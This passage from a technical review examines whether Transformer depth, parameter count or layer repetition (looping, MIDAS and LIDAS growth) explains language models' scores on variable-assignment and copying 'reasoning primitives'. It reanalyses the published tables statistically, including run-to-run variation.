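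Researchers have since proved related limits without the conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) shows that a Transformer with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a power of the length of the text. Its task is more complicated than p-hop, and a similar proof for plain multi-hop lookup still seemed to be missing, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves a small case, that a single attention layer with k heads can't solve the task for k + 1 hops.

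Sanford and colleagues also trained networks with two to six layers on texts of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8, and six for 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns closely resembled the intermediate pointers of the construction. The network of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, moved the value roughly one link at a time. It had 12 layers for at most four lookups, so doubling was unnecessary.

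### One layer, used six times

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) used p-hop induction to test whether a long chain requires many parameters or only many layers. Each text had 256 letters from an alphabet of four, so chance is 25%. They trained on 4 million examples and tested on 262,000.

| Distinct layers | Times applied | Network depth | Accuracy, p = 16 | Accuracy, p = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
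| 1 | 6 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A single layer applied six times did as well as six separate layers, with a sixth of the layer parameters. Performance on this task depends on network depth and hardly at all on extra parameters. The doubling method helps explain this because it repeats one operation. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer with at most three attention heads can solve p-hop induction if it runs ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times.

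The single layer applied once scores 48.9% on 262,000 test problems, which is about 280 standard errors above chance, so luck can't explain it. Its chance-corrected score is 32%, but it probably doesn't solve a third of the problems. One-layer Transformers don't normally form induction heads, so this network probably can't make even one hop reliably, let alone 16. Its accuracy is also the same for 32 hops as for 16, although a chain twice as long should be harder to follow. Partial elimination could explain the score, since a guesser that could rule out two of the four letters would get 50%.

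Saunshi and colleagues don't identify the shortcut, but the way they generated the problems suggests one, though this is a conjecture. They placed the chain's stops at random through the text and filled the gaps with letters that wouldn't disturb the chain. If the stops are spread evenly, the last one is usually near the beginning, at around the 15th letter for p = 16 and the 8th for p = 32. The gap between two stops also can't contain the letter the hop has to match, or the hop would land in the wrong place. A network could therefore learn something about the answer from which letters are common or missing near the beginning.

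The same doubt applies to the three-layer network, although it scored much higher, reaching 97.2% at p = 16. The doubling construction uses six layers for p = 16, and the four-layer networks of Sanford and colleagues managed only 4 hops. The accuracy doesn't show whether the three-layer network found a more efficient method, perhaps because it had eight heads per layer, or exploited regularities in the problems.

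The same caution applies to the MIDAS model's above-chance scores at chain depth 1. A researcher could test whether the model followed a link by changing one statement in the middle of the chain, for instance from g=u to g=r, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### From purpose-trained to pretrained models

By the formula above, three layers are enough for chain depth 2, and the conventional 1-billion-parameter models in the Google papers have 24. Even if a real network needs several layers for each idealised one, a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain these models' near-chance scores at chain depths 1 and 2.

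A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer network and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Even a single hop can therefore take a long time to learn if the matching words are far apart.

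Ordinary text also gives a model much less reason to learn chains. All of the programs Wu and colleagues used required a lookup, and three quarters required a chain, yet their network still relied on a shortcut for thousands of training steps. Web text and code contain plenty of repeated phrases and single assignments, but probably few places where predicting the next word requires following a value through two or three renamed variables. A pretrained model could therefore lower its loss for a long time without learning to follow chains. This could explain why the 2025 looped model nearly mastered single lookups but not chains, though there are other possible explanations.

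A purpose-trained network also never has to work out what the task is. A pretrained model has to infer it from a few examples, ignore the variables in those examples, and answer in the right format. It could have a working lookup mechanism and still score near chance because it fails at one of these steps.

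## Pretraining experiments that change how the layers are built or reused

A conventional 24-layer model has more than enough layers to follow two links, but it is unclear whether pretraining teaches it to use them that way. Two research groups have changed the way layers are built or reused, either by copying layers to grow the network or by running the same layers several times. They pretrained their models on ordinary text, then tested them on the reasoning primitives with five-shot prompts. The standard errors below again assume 1,000 problems per task.

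### How MIDAS grows a network

For their 2024 study, Saunshi and colleagues trained eight models of about a billion parameters: one conventional model, five grown with MIDAS under different settings, and two grown with an older method. They report scores on the primitives for two of them, the conventional model and a MIDAS model grown in blocks of four layers.

In a network of n blocks, the middle block that MIDAS copies is number ⌈n/2⌉, counting from the input. A schedule sets how long each stage lasts. With k stages and T training steps in total, stage i gets

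$$T_i = \frac{i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} j^{\alpha}}\, T$$

A larger α leaves more of the training for the deeper stages. The MIDAS model in the primitives test used α = 2, which gives this timetable:

| Stage | Layers | Share of training steps | Block copied at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1% | the only one |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4% | first of two |
| 3 | 12 | 9.9% | second of three |
| 4 | 16 | 17.6% | second of four |
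| 5 | 20 | 27.5% | third of five |
| 6 | 24 | 39.6% | none |

An average training step therefore runs 19.4 layers instead of 24, which accounts for the reported 24% speedup. But the copying is uneven, with five of the final six blocks descending from the first block of the eight-layer network and only the last from the second.

The older method, gradual stacking, copies the last block instead of a middle one. Saunshi and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because the last layers of a Transformer do a different job from the rest, and copying them puts layers suited to the end of the network elsewhere. With the same schedule and block size, gradual stacking scored 31.6 on open-book questions, below the conventional model's 33.3, while MIDAS scored 36.3. Growing the model is evidently not enough by itself to produce the benefit, at least on those questions. Nobody has published primitive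 scores for gradual stacking.

With identical training data, the conventional and MIDAS models reached losses of 1.996 and 2.009 on held-out text, so the MIDAS model's perplexity was about 1.3% worse. These are the five-shot results, with variable assignment averaged over the three templates:

| Task | Chance | Conventional | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, random letters | 10% | 14.9% | 24.3% |
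| Copying, real words | 10% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Chain depth 0 | 20% | 44.0% | 71.5% |
| Chain depth 1 | 20% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| Chain depth 2 | 20% | 18.5% | 19.6% |

The gain on single lookups is by far the largest. The 24.3% score on random letters is also good evidence of copying, since it is 3.4 standard errors above the 20% a model would get by merely avoiding repeated words. Both models are at chance at chain depth 2.

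Saunshi and colleagues suspected that repetition was the explanation. They found that the copied blocks still had very similar weights at the end of training, although nothing had forced them to stay similar. A MIDAS model is thus something like a looped model whose repeated blocks differ slightly, and this resemblance led to the next study.

### Running four layers six times

In 2025, Saunshi and colleagues pretrained looped models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The reference model had 24 distinct layers and about a billion parameters. Each looped model had 4, 6, 8 or 12 distinct layers, repeated to reach a total depth of 24. In the table, "plain" means a model with the same number of distinct layers, each run once.

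The primitives score averages only variable-assignment tasks, at chain depths 0 and 1, so guessing earns 20%.

| Distinct layers | Plain: perplexity | Plain: primitives | Looped: perplexity | Looped: primitives | % Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.40 | 47.5% | – | – | – |
| 12 | 8.16 | 35.7% | 7.90 | 51.2% | 131% |
| 12, only the middle 4 looped | 8.16 | 35.7% | 7.81 | 56.5% | 176% |
| 8 | 8.75 | 33.0% | 8.19 | 55.3% | 153% |
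| 6 | 9.25 | 24.1% | 8.42 | 56.1% | 136% |
| 4 | 10.12 | 19.4% | 8.79 | 56.9% | 133% |

Every looped model beat the 24-layer model on the primitives but predicted text less well. In the smallest and most striking case, four layers scored 19.4%, which is chance, when run once and 56.9% when run six times.

The last column is a measure that Saunshi and colleagues devised to compare groups of tasks. It gives the part of the distance between the plain shallow model and the 24-layer model that looping covers:

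$$\%\,\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{looped} - \text{plain shallow}}{\text{24-layer} - \text{plain shallow}}$$

For four layers, this is (56.9 − 19.4)/(47.5 − 19.4) = 37.5/28.1, or 133%. In the paper's interpretation, a value near 0% suggests that a task needs parameters, and a value near 100% suggests that it needs network depth and hardly any extra parameters. The same four-layer comparison gives much lower values for perplexity (48%) and closed-book questions (52%) than for the primitives.

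When the plain model is guessing, its score is the chance level c, and the formula becomes (looped − c)/(24-layer − c), the ratio of two chance-corrected scores. With c = 20%, that ratio is 134%, almost exactly the published figure. Replacing the plain model with an untrained network would have given about the same result. So the 133% means that the looped model's advantage over guessing is a third larger than the 24-layer model's. It doesn't measure how much the four plain layers had learned, because their accuracy can't go meaningfully below chance.

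The percentages also don't show the size of the gains. The 131% for twelve layers and the 133% for four are nearly equal, but the first comes from a gain of 15.5 points and the second from one of 37.5. The first is also much more sensitive to the 24-layer model's score. If another training run of that model had scored 5 points higher, the 131% would drop to 92% and the 133% to 113%.

### Where the looped model's lead comes from

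The looped model's lead over the 24-layer model comes almost entirely from single lookups, although chained lookups are the part of the test that should need network depth. The 24-layer model scored 71.1% and 72.5% at chain depth 0. Its average over all four tasks is 47.5%, so its two scores at chain depth 1 must average about 23.2%. The four-layer looped model scored 24.8% on both tasks at chain depth 1. That lead of 1.6 points is only 1.2 standard errors, whereas the lead at chain depth 0 is about 17 points.

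This also explains why so many looped models score between 55% and 57%, just below the 60% that a model can get without following links.

The plain four-layer model's score is odd for the opposite reason. In theory, two layers are enough for a single lookup, so the model didn't score at chance because it had too few layers for the lookup itself. It may have lacked the layers to work out what the prompt was asking for, or its training may not have taught it to look up values at all. In either case, looping helped in some way other than letting the model chain more lookups together.

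Saunshi and colleagues also varied the number of loops. They ran a four-layer block 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 times and compared each version with a plain model of the same network depth D. In both series, accuracy followed

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

with diminishing returns from each added layer. On the primitives, α was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding new layers. Both curves begin with the same four-layer model at chance, however, and a logarithmic curve has no floor. The slopes therefore depend partly on a point where accuracy had stopped registering differences in ability.

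### Making layers alike without tying them

Perhaps a model doesn't need to loop at all, as long as its layers resemble one another. To test this, Saunshi and colleagues trained ordinary 24-layer models with an extra term in the loss that rewards similarity between corresponding layers of neighbouring blocks. With blocks of four, layer 1 should resemble layer 5, layer 5 should resemble layer 9, and so on. Similarity here means the cosine between two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In outline, training minimises

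$$\text{loss} = \text{text-prediction loss} - \lambda \times \text{average cosine similarity}$$

where λ sets the strength of the reward. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would push the layers apart. It must be a slip, because the cosines ended up at about 0.98 or higher.)

| Block size | λ | Perplexity | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 7.40 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 7.41 | 42.5% |
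| 4 | 10 | 7.38 | 57.2% |
| 6 | 10 | 7.40 | 55.8% |
| 8 | 10 | 7.43 | 56.3% |
| 12 | 10 | 7.51 | 50.7% |

With a strong reward and blocks of four, the model matched the best score from a looped model with no loss in perplexity. This may be the most informative experiment of the four studies, because the regularised and conventional models have the same number of layers and parameters and differ only in the pressure towards similar layers. Layer count and parameter count therefore cannot explain the gain of almost 10 points.

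In the second row, however, a weak reward lowered the score by 5 points, about five standard errors, so the choice of test problems can't explain the drop. Either a weak reward hurts and a strong one helps, which would be strange, or two training runs with nearly the same settings can differ by this much. Saunshi and colleagues don't discuss the drop.

### The same methods on different models

Kapl and colleagues (2025) were the first other group to test these findings. They used two designs from the SmolLM family of small open models. One has 360 million parameters and 32 layers, and was trained on about 200 billion tokens. The other has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. The smaller design has more layers, but they are much narrower.

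Their growth schedule used α = 1, which trains the shallow stages for longer than the 2024 schedule did. For the larger design, the growth steps came after about 8,100, 24,300, 48,600, 81,000 and 121,400 of the 200,000 training steps. Growth cut the total training computation to about 77% of the conventional amount. At each growth step they copied the optimiser's running averages along with the weights, and they never reset the learning rate.

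They also trained a control that neither grows nor loops but uses LayerNorm scaling (LN-Scaling), which divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. Its inventors meant it to counter the "curse of depth", the tendency of later layers in ordinary Transformers to contribute little.

These are the copying scores, where chance is 10% and avoiding repeated words earns 20%:

| Model | 360M, random letters | 360M, real words | 1.7B, random letters | 1.7B, real words |
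|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 15.5% | 13.3% | 16.8% | 23.6% |
| MIDAS | 13.8% | 14.1% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| LIDAS | 14.2% | 19.7% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| LN-Scaling | 17.9% | 16.4% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| LN-Scaling and LIDAS | 21.9% | 19.8% | 17.0% | 23.0% |

The copying advantage that MIDAS showed in 2024 did not reappear. At 1.7 billion parameters, MIDAS beat the conventional model by 2.5 points on random letters, or 1.5 standard errors, and by 1 point on real words. LIDAS did much better than both. But when Kapl and colleagues combined LIDAS with LN-Scaling, each of which had raised copying scores on its own, the scores fell back to the conventional model's level.

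The averages over all five primitives, where guessing earns 16%, look like this:

| Model | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30.06% | 34.84% |
| MIDAS | 28.18% | 40.88% |
| LIDAS | 31.20% | 47.34% |
| LN-Scaling | 31.38% | 44.38% |
| LN-Scaling and MIDAS | 33.04% | – |
| LN-Scaling and LIDAS | 35.30% | 43.32% |

The 2024 models average 31.4% (conventional) and 51.3% (MIDAS) on the same five tasks, counting only chain depth 0. That 20-point lead fell to 6 points in the larger models and became a 2-point deficit in the smaller ones. The studies differ in training text, objective and growth schedule, so it is unclear which of these differences reduced the lead.

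LN-Scaling raised scores on the primitives by 1.3 points at 360 million parameters and 9.5 points at 1.7 billion, more than MIDAS did. Kapl and colleagues say that LN-Scaling brings only minor improvements that fade in the larger model, which is fair for most of their benchmarks but not for the primitives.

They propose that growth helps because grown models make better use of their later layers. To measure this, they removed each layer's output in turn and recorded how much the predictions for later tokens changed, then computed the average layer number weighted by those changes. This "depth score" was higher for the grown models than for the conventional one, as their explanation requires. LN-Scaling lowered the depth score, but the LN-Scaling model still did much better than the conventional one on the primitives. Heavier use of the later layers therefore isn't necessary for a better score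 on the primitives, although it might still be how the grown models get theirs.

### What a second training run changed

To check that their findings were not an accident of one run, Kapl and colleagues trained three of the 360-million-parameter models again. They changed the random starting weights and the order of the data and kept everything else. Their verdict is that "the relative ranking of methods is preserved". On the reasoning primitives, it is not:

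| Model | First run | Second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30.06% | 29.92% | −0.14 |
| MIDAS | 28.18% | 34.08% | +5.90 |
| LIDAS | 31.20% | 37.14% | +5.94 |

LIDAS came first in both runs. MIDAS came last in the first run but second in the next, ahead of the conventional model. Averaged over both runs, MIDAS beats the conventional model by 1.1 points and LIDAS beats it by 4.2. On math word problems, however, LIDAS came last in the second run.

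The changes of almost 6 points come from training, since they are too large to be caused by the test problems. The standard error of a five-task average is about 0.6 points, and when Kapl and colleagues published new scores for the first-run models in 2026, no average had changed by more than 0.7 points.

Three pairs of runs permit a rough estimate of how much training varies. If d is the change in each pair, the standard deviation between runs is

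$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum d^2}{2 \times 3}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.14^2 + 5.90^2 + 5.94^2}{6}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The difference in score between two models, each trained once, would then have a standard deviation of 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points. That is more than five times the uncertainty from the test problems.

| Comparison with the conventional model | Lead | Lead divided by 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
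| MIDAS, 1.7B (2025) | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| LN-Scaling, 1.7B (2025) | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| LIDAS, 1.7B (2025) | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| MIDAS, 1B (2024) | 19.9 | 4.1 |

An estimate from three pairs is very uncertain, and larger models may vary less. The conventional model's scores barely changed, so perhaps only the grown models are unstable. Still, the table suggests treating the 2024 lead as real, the LIDAS lead as probable and the 2025 MIDAS lead as unproven.

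LIDAS leads MIDAS by 6.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, but this difference is especially doubtful. The two methods differ only when the number of blocks is even, which happens at two of the five growth steps of a 24-layer model, from 8 layers to 12 and from 16 to 20. Kapl and colleagues attribute the lead to LIDAS's more symmetrical pattern of copies. That is plausible, since LIDAS also beat MIDAS in both small runs, but a gap of this size could also arise between two runs of the same method.

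### Growing against looping

In early 2026, Kapl and colleagues compared grown and looped models, using the same two designs and training data. As in the Google study, they compared each looped model with a conventional model that has the same number of parameters and with one that has the same depth, which needs the same inference compute.

| Design | Distinct layers | Plain | Looped to full network depth |
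|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, network depth 32 | 4 | 14.00% | 17.00% |
| | 8 | 19.78% | 20.02% |
| | 16 | 21.62% | 31.26% |
| | 32 | 30.04% | – |
| 1.7B, network depth 24 | 4 | 16.58% | 33.84% |
| | 12 | 35.42% | 41.22% |
| | 12, only the middle 4 looped | 35.42% | 39.88% |
| | 24 | 34.62% | – |

The grown models in the same comparison scored 28.42% (MIDAS) and 31.58% (LIDAS) in the smaller design, and 40.88% and 48.02% in the larger.

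Several small models score at or near the level of guessing, which is 16%, or 20% if the model also avoids repeated words in copying. In the 360M design, the plain 4-layer model scores below 16%, the looped 4-layer model scores between 16% and 20%, and both 8-layer models are within a quarter of a point of 20%. We can learn little about looping by comparing these models, because none of them shows clear signs of doing the tasks.

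Where scores were above the floor, looping helped at equal parameter counts. It added 17 points to the four-layer version of the 1.7B design, 6 points to the twelve-layer version, and almost 10 points to the sixteen-layer version of the 360M design. At equal inference compute, the results were mixed. Looped models with about half the conventional number of layers scored higher than the conventional models, by 1.2 points in the 360M design and 6.6 points in the 1.7B design. But the 1.7B looped model with only four distinct layers scored 33.84%, compared with 34.62% for the conventional model. In the 2025 Google study, the same arrangement, four layers run six times, had beaten the 24-layer model by more than 9 points, though on a different mix of tasks.

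In the table's 1.7B design, doubling the number of plain layers from 12 to 24 did not improve the score on the primitives, even though it also doubled the layer parameters. The model scored 35.42% with 12 layers and 34.62% with 24. The deeper model did predict text better, with a loss of 1.96 against 2.01.

It also makes the % Gap measure meaningless. Looping twelve layers raised the score by 5.8 points, but the 24-layer model scored 0.8 points lower than the 12-layer model, so the % Gap would be −725%.

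There is another reason for doubt in the text prediction results. In the 2025 study, looping a set of layers always improved perplexity. Here, the fully looped 12-layer model had a loss of 2.07 and the version with a looped middle had 2.05, both worse than the 2.01 of the same number of plain layers run once. Extra computation shouldn't make a well-trained model worse at predicting text. Kapl and colleagues used the baseline's training settings for every model and note that tuning them for looped or grown models might improve the results, so the looped models may have had an unsuitable learning rate.

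### A larger study without the primitives

Few other pretraining studies from 2026 have used these tasks. *UpLoop* gives variable-assignment scores for its looped models, but their chain depth is uncertain, as described above. In October, Kapl and colleagues extended the comparison to a 36-layer design with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They didn't report primitive scores, but they directly examined the attention heads that copying depends on.

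Researchers fed each model a random sequence twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. The strongest heads in the LIDAS model scored higher than those in the conventional model, while those in the looped model scored close to the conventional model's. Ten of the LIDAS model's twelve strongest heads descended from just two early induction heads in the original four-layer network.

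Multiplying good heads in this way could explain the 1.7B LIDAS model's high copying scores, but not the 360M model's 14.2% on random letters.

A second experiment used handwritten characters instead of text. In each problem, a small Transformer saw eight labelled characters and had to give the label of a ninth. If each character always has the same label, the network can either memorise the labels or match the ninth character to one of the eight. Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional 12-layer network, a grown one, a four-layer block run three times, and a plain four-layer network, with four training runs each. To measure matching separately, they tested the networks on unfamiliar characters with freshly assigned labels.

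All the networks first learned to match, then partly lost the ability as they memorised more. The grown and looped networks kept more of it than the 12-layer network, but the grown network ended up only about as accurate as the plain four-layer network at both matching and memorising. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every problem so that only matching could work, the plain four-layer network again learned sooner than the 12-layer network, as did the grown and looped networks.

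A network of four plain layers is neither deep nor repetitive, but like grown and looped networks, it has few distinct layers, at least early in training. Having fewer separate layers to adjust may push a network towards using its context, which may be part of why growing and looping help. This can't be the full explanation in language models, because four plain layers scored at chance on the primitives.

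### Network depth, parameters or repetition

Saunshi and colleagues concluded from their looped models that many reasoning problems require network depth but not necessarily many parameters. Kapl and colleagues describe growing and looping as two ways to make a model refine its answer step by step.

The best evidence that network depth helps comes from making more passes through the same number of distinct layers. With four layers, the score rose from 19.4% to 56.9% for the Google design and from 16.58% to 33.84% for the 1.7B SmolLM design. These gains are far larger than the estimated variation between runs, and added parameters can't explain them because the extra passes add none.

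The other half of the conclusion, that parameters matter little, holds only down to a certain size. In the 360M design, running four layers eight times or eight layers four times gives a network depth of 32, the same as the conventional model, but the scores of 17.00% and 20.02% are far below its 30.04%. The published widths make it possible to work out how many parameters the distinct layers hold, leaving out the word embeddings:

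| Looped model | Parameters in distinct layers | Primitives | Conventional model of equal network depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360M design, 4 layers | 39 million | 17.00% | 30.04% |
| 360M design, 8 layers | 79 million | 20.02% | 30.04% |
| 360M design, 16 layers | 157 million | 31.26% | 30.04% |
| 1.7B design, 4 layers | 268 million | 33.84% | 34.62% |
| 1.7B design, 12 layers | 805 million | 41.22% | 34.62% |

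Looping kept up with the conventional model at 157 million parameters and above, and failed at 79 million and below. This threshold is rough because the two designs also differ in width and training tokens. Their layers also differ greatly in size, and four layers of the 1.7B design hold more parameters than sixteen of the smaller one. Kapl and colleagues give a similar threshold, saying that looped models need to keep roughly half of the conventional model's distinct layers to beat it.

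Depth and parameter count can't explain the remaining differences. The grown models, the regularised models and the LN-Scaling model all finish with the same number of layers and parameters as their conventional counterparts, and some lead by 10 points or more. Similar layers are an obvious common factor in growth and regularisation. LN-Scaling doesn't copy or tie anything, so its lead needs another explanation, or another training run to see whether it repeats.

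For copying and single lookups, the experiments support the view that a model needs enough parameters and enough network depth, and that its training then determines how much of either it uses to look things up. They provide little evidence about chained lookup, because no reported score in the four studies exceeds 28.3% at chain depth 1 with a five-shot prompt, though the averages for the regularised models may hide higher individual scores.

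### What it would take to settle the question

No study compared a looped model with a shallow, wide model that uses the same amount of computation. Running four layers six times takes six times as much computation per token as running them once, so the jump from 19.4% to 56.9% could reflect more computation rather than more consecutive steps. Testing a four-layer model whose layers each use about six times as much computation would distinguish between these explanations. That model would also have many more parameters, so if it still failed, the case for network depth would be much stronger.

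Using settings tuned for conventional training biases these comparisons toward the baseline. In 2024, Saunshi and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for conventional training, and Kapl and colleagues also trained their grown models with the conventional settings. A grown model that beats the baseline this way would probably win by at least as much with settings tuned for it. The settings might also help explain why some looped models lose, such as the smallest ones in the 360M design.

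Kapl and colleagues report only average scores for the looped models of 2026, although they must have had the five scores behind each average. Separate copying and variable-assignment scores would help a great deal, because an average of 20% could come from a model that avoids repeated words and guesses the rest, or from one that has a little real skill at single lookups and none at copying.

More training runs would take the most compute of anything needed, but they are feasible. If runs vary by 3.4 points, an 80% chance of confirming LIDAS's 4.2-point lead in the 360M design would require about eleven runs of each model. Based on Kapl and colleagues' hardware figures, one conventional run takes about 2,300 GPU-hours at this size and 13,800 at 1.7 billion parameters. All 22 small runs would therefore take roughly as many GPU-hours as three or four large ones.

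## Experiments on trained models: more examples, fine-tuning, mathematical data and rearranged layers

A model that scores 20% on variable assignment may have no way of looking up values, or it may have one but fail to use it on the test prompts. The score alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have taken models that have finished most or all of their pretraining and changed one thing, such as the number of examples in the prompt or the order of the layers.

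### More examples in the prompt

Extra examples don't change a model's weights, so if they raise its accuracy, the network must already have contained whatever produced the improvement. Kapl and colleagues gave their 2026 models increasing numbers of solved examples, up to the context limit. In pretraining this was 2,048 tokens, enough for perhaps a few dozen short problems.

The grown and looped models gained more from the added examples than the conventional model, which often improved little or not at all. With enough examples, the model that loops only its middle four layers sometimes overtook LIDAS. Scores on some primitives did not improve with more examples. The paper plots the curves for every task but does not give a table of scores or discuss the individual exceptions.

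A score that rises with more solved examples is better evidence of reasoning on variable assignment than on copying. In copying, the examples might teach a model only to avoid repeated words, a shortcut that would raise its score from 10% to 20% and that doesn't exist in variable assignment.

A flat curve is harder to interpret because each new example makes the task clearer but also adds outdated values. After 30 examples at chain depth 0, an average letter has had about six values. Errors caused by the old assignments could cancel out the accuracy a model gains from the clearer task.

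### Fine-tuning on 64 problems

Both 2024 models scored at chance on chain depth 2 with five examples in the prompt, so Saunshi and colleagues fine-tuned them. They used 32 problems at chain depth 1 and 32 at chain depth 2, all in the code template and without solved examples. Each training step used all 64 problems. Because the results could depend on which problems were drawn for such a small set, they fine-tuned each model separately on three different sets.

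They tested the models on 1,000 new problems after every step from 200 to 300 and averaged the results. By then, the models had long been answering all their training problems correctly.

| Chain depth | Model | Five-shot accuracy | After fine-tuning | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conventional | 21.6% | 43.75% | 5.54 |
| 1 | MIDAS | 28.3% | 68.54% | 7.69 |
| 2 | Conventional | 19.0% | 23.88% | 1.56 |
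| 2 | MIDAS | 19.5% | 44.97% | 7.26 |

The MIDAS model leads by 24.8 points at chain depth 1 and 21.1 at chain depth 2. Dividing each standard deviation by √3 gives the standard error of a three-run average, and both leads are more than four standard errors. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of training problems. The standard deviations don't capture variation between pretraining runs, because there was only one pretrained model of each kind.

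The conventional model's 23.9% at chain depth 2 is barely distinguishable from guessing, because with so few runs its 95% interval reaches down to almost exactly the chance score of 20%. The model got every training problem right, so it must have memorised most of the chain-depth-2 answers without learning how to find new ones.

The MIDAS model didn't fully learn the procedure either. After correction for chance, its 68.5% accuracy corresponds to completing two lookups on about 61% of problems. If each lookup succeeded independently at the same rate, the model would score about 58% at chain depth 2, which takes three lookups, but it scored only 45%.

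Kapl and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own models, again using the code template and equal numbers of problems at the two chain depths. With 64 problems, LIDAS and the model with the looped middle scored above chance, while the conventional model stayed close to chance even with 128. All the grown and looped models still beat the conventional model with larger training sets. At chain depth 2, the fully looped model eventually matched LIDAS, and the model with the looped middle did better than both.

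Of the two conventional models, the 2024 one reached 43.75% at chain depth 1 after 64 problems, while the 2026 one, which has a similar number of layers, was still near chance after 128. The models were pretrained on different text, and their fine-tuning settings may also have differed, so the 2026 result doesn't show that conventionally trained models generally need more than 128 examples.

### Latent ability or faster learning

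Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already had, or it might teach a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can start from the same score and improve with more data, so neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates them.

They propose measuring how much usable information the model takes from the training examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on the i-th training answer just before it learns from that answer, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new problems. For n examples, the excess description length is

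$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

It is large if the model gave the answers low probability at first but later gives new answers high probability. If the answers are random, its expected value is about zero, because memorising them does not help the model with new problems.

Neither group published the losses needed for this calculation, but the approach still gives an upper limit on the information in the answers. A model that guesses evenly among five numbers needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to learn which one is right. The answers to 64 problems therefore contain at most 149 bits, about as much as 19 characters of text at eight bits each. A model is unlikely to learn a procedure for following chains from nothing with so little information. Wu, Geiger and Millière used 450,000 programs to train a small Transformer from random weights on a similar task. Most of what the MIDAS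 model needed was probably in place before fine-tuning, even though its five-shot score at chain depth 2 was at chance.

The model may have started with only part of the ability, a working single lookup, on which it scored 86% in the code template. If it then learned from the 64 problems to apply that lookup again, "latent ability" and "faster learning" would describe the same event.

One comparison by Kapl and colleagues separates a model's latent abilities from the effects of fine-tuning. They untied the repeated layers of their looped models during fine-tuning, so that each copy could change independently. The tied and untied versions computed exactly the same thing at the start, so they had the same latent abilities. The untied versions consistently ended up with lower scores despite having more parameters to adjust, so the difference must have arisen during fine-tuning. A plausible reason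 is that, in a tied model, what the model learns from an example in one pass through the block also applies to every other pass.

Even a very small conventional model can learn the task with more training. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*T^2MLR*, 2026) fine-tuned models with about 135 million parameters, pretrained on only 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their conventional Transformer did so well on the original variable-assignment problems that they raised the chain depth from 2 to 5 to make the comparison between models informative. Small size is therefore a poor explanation for chance-level scores at chain depth 2.

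At the higher chain depth, their design beat the conventional one. It feeds a middle layer's output for the previous token into an earlier layer for the current token, so intermediate results can carry over without the model writing them down. This makes training two to four times slower. When the researchers gave the conventional model the same training time, it did better on general language benchmarks, but they didn't report an equal-time comparison for variable assignment.

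A fine-tuned model may be highly accurate only on the chain lengths it was trained on. A stricter test is to train on short chains and test on longer ones, as *SanSi* (2026) did with a looped model. In one task, five people swap objects in pairs and the model must identify who ends up with a given object, so guessing scores 20%. Training used up to eight relevant swaps, and testing used up to sixteen.

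The looped model was at least 75% accurate for up to two swaps with one pass through its loop, and for up to nine with eight passes. Qwen3.5-4B, a conventional model with about three times as many parameters, reached that accuracy for only up to three swaps. After four times as much training, it was still at chance on lengths it had not been trained on. Following swaps requires state tracking, which is harder than following fixed assignments, so a conventional model might do better on longer variable chains. Neither fine-tuning study of the primitives tested chains longer than those in its training set.

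### Mathematical text at the end of pretraining

Training data is an alternative explanation for reasoning ability. The pretraining experiments held the text constant, so they did not measure its effect.

Kapl and colleagues changed the text during the cooldown, the last 30,000 of 200,000 training steps, when the learning rate falls. The standard mixture contained 6% mathematical text, from a collection called OpenWebMath. They raised this to 20% and compared two other collections, FineMath and Nemotron. These are the results for the 360-million-parameter models, with guessing on the primitives at 16%:

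| Model | Mathematical text | Word problems | Primitives | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Standard | 3.69% | 30.04% | 1.06% |
| | FineMath, 20% | 13.46% | 30.10% | 2.12% |
| | Nemotron, 20% | 21.15% | 35.70% | 3.41% |
| MIDAS | Standard | 4.39% | 28.42% | 1.44% |
| | FineMath, 20% | 14.68% | 32.84% | 3.49% |
| | Nemotron, 20% | 23.70% | 38.42% | 4.09% |
| LIDAS | Standard | 4.36% | 31.58% | 1.36% |
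| | FineMath, 20% | 16.54% | 40.12% | 3.94% |
| | Nemotron, 20% | 25.64% | 42.20% | 6.07% |

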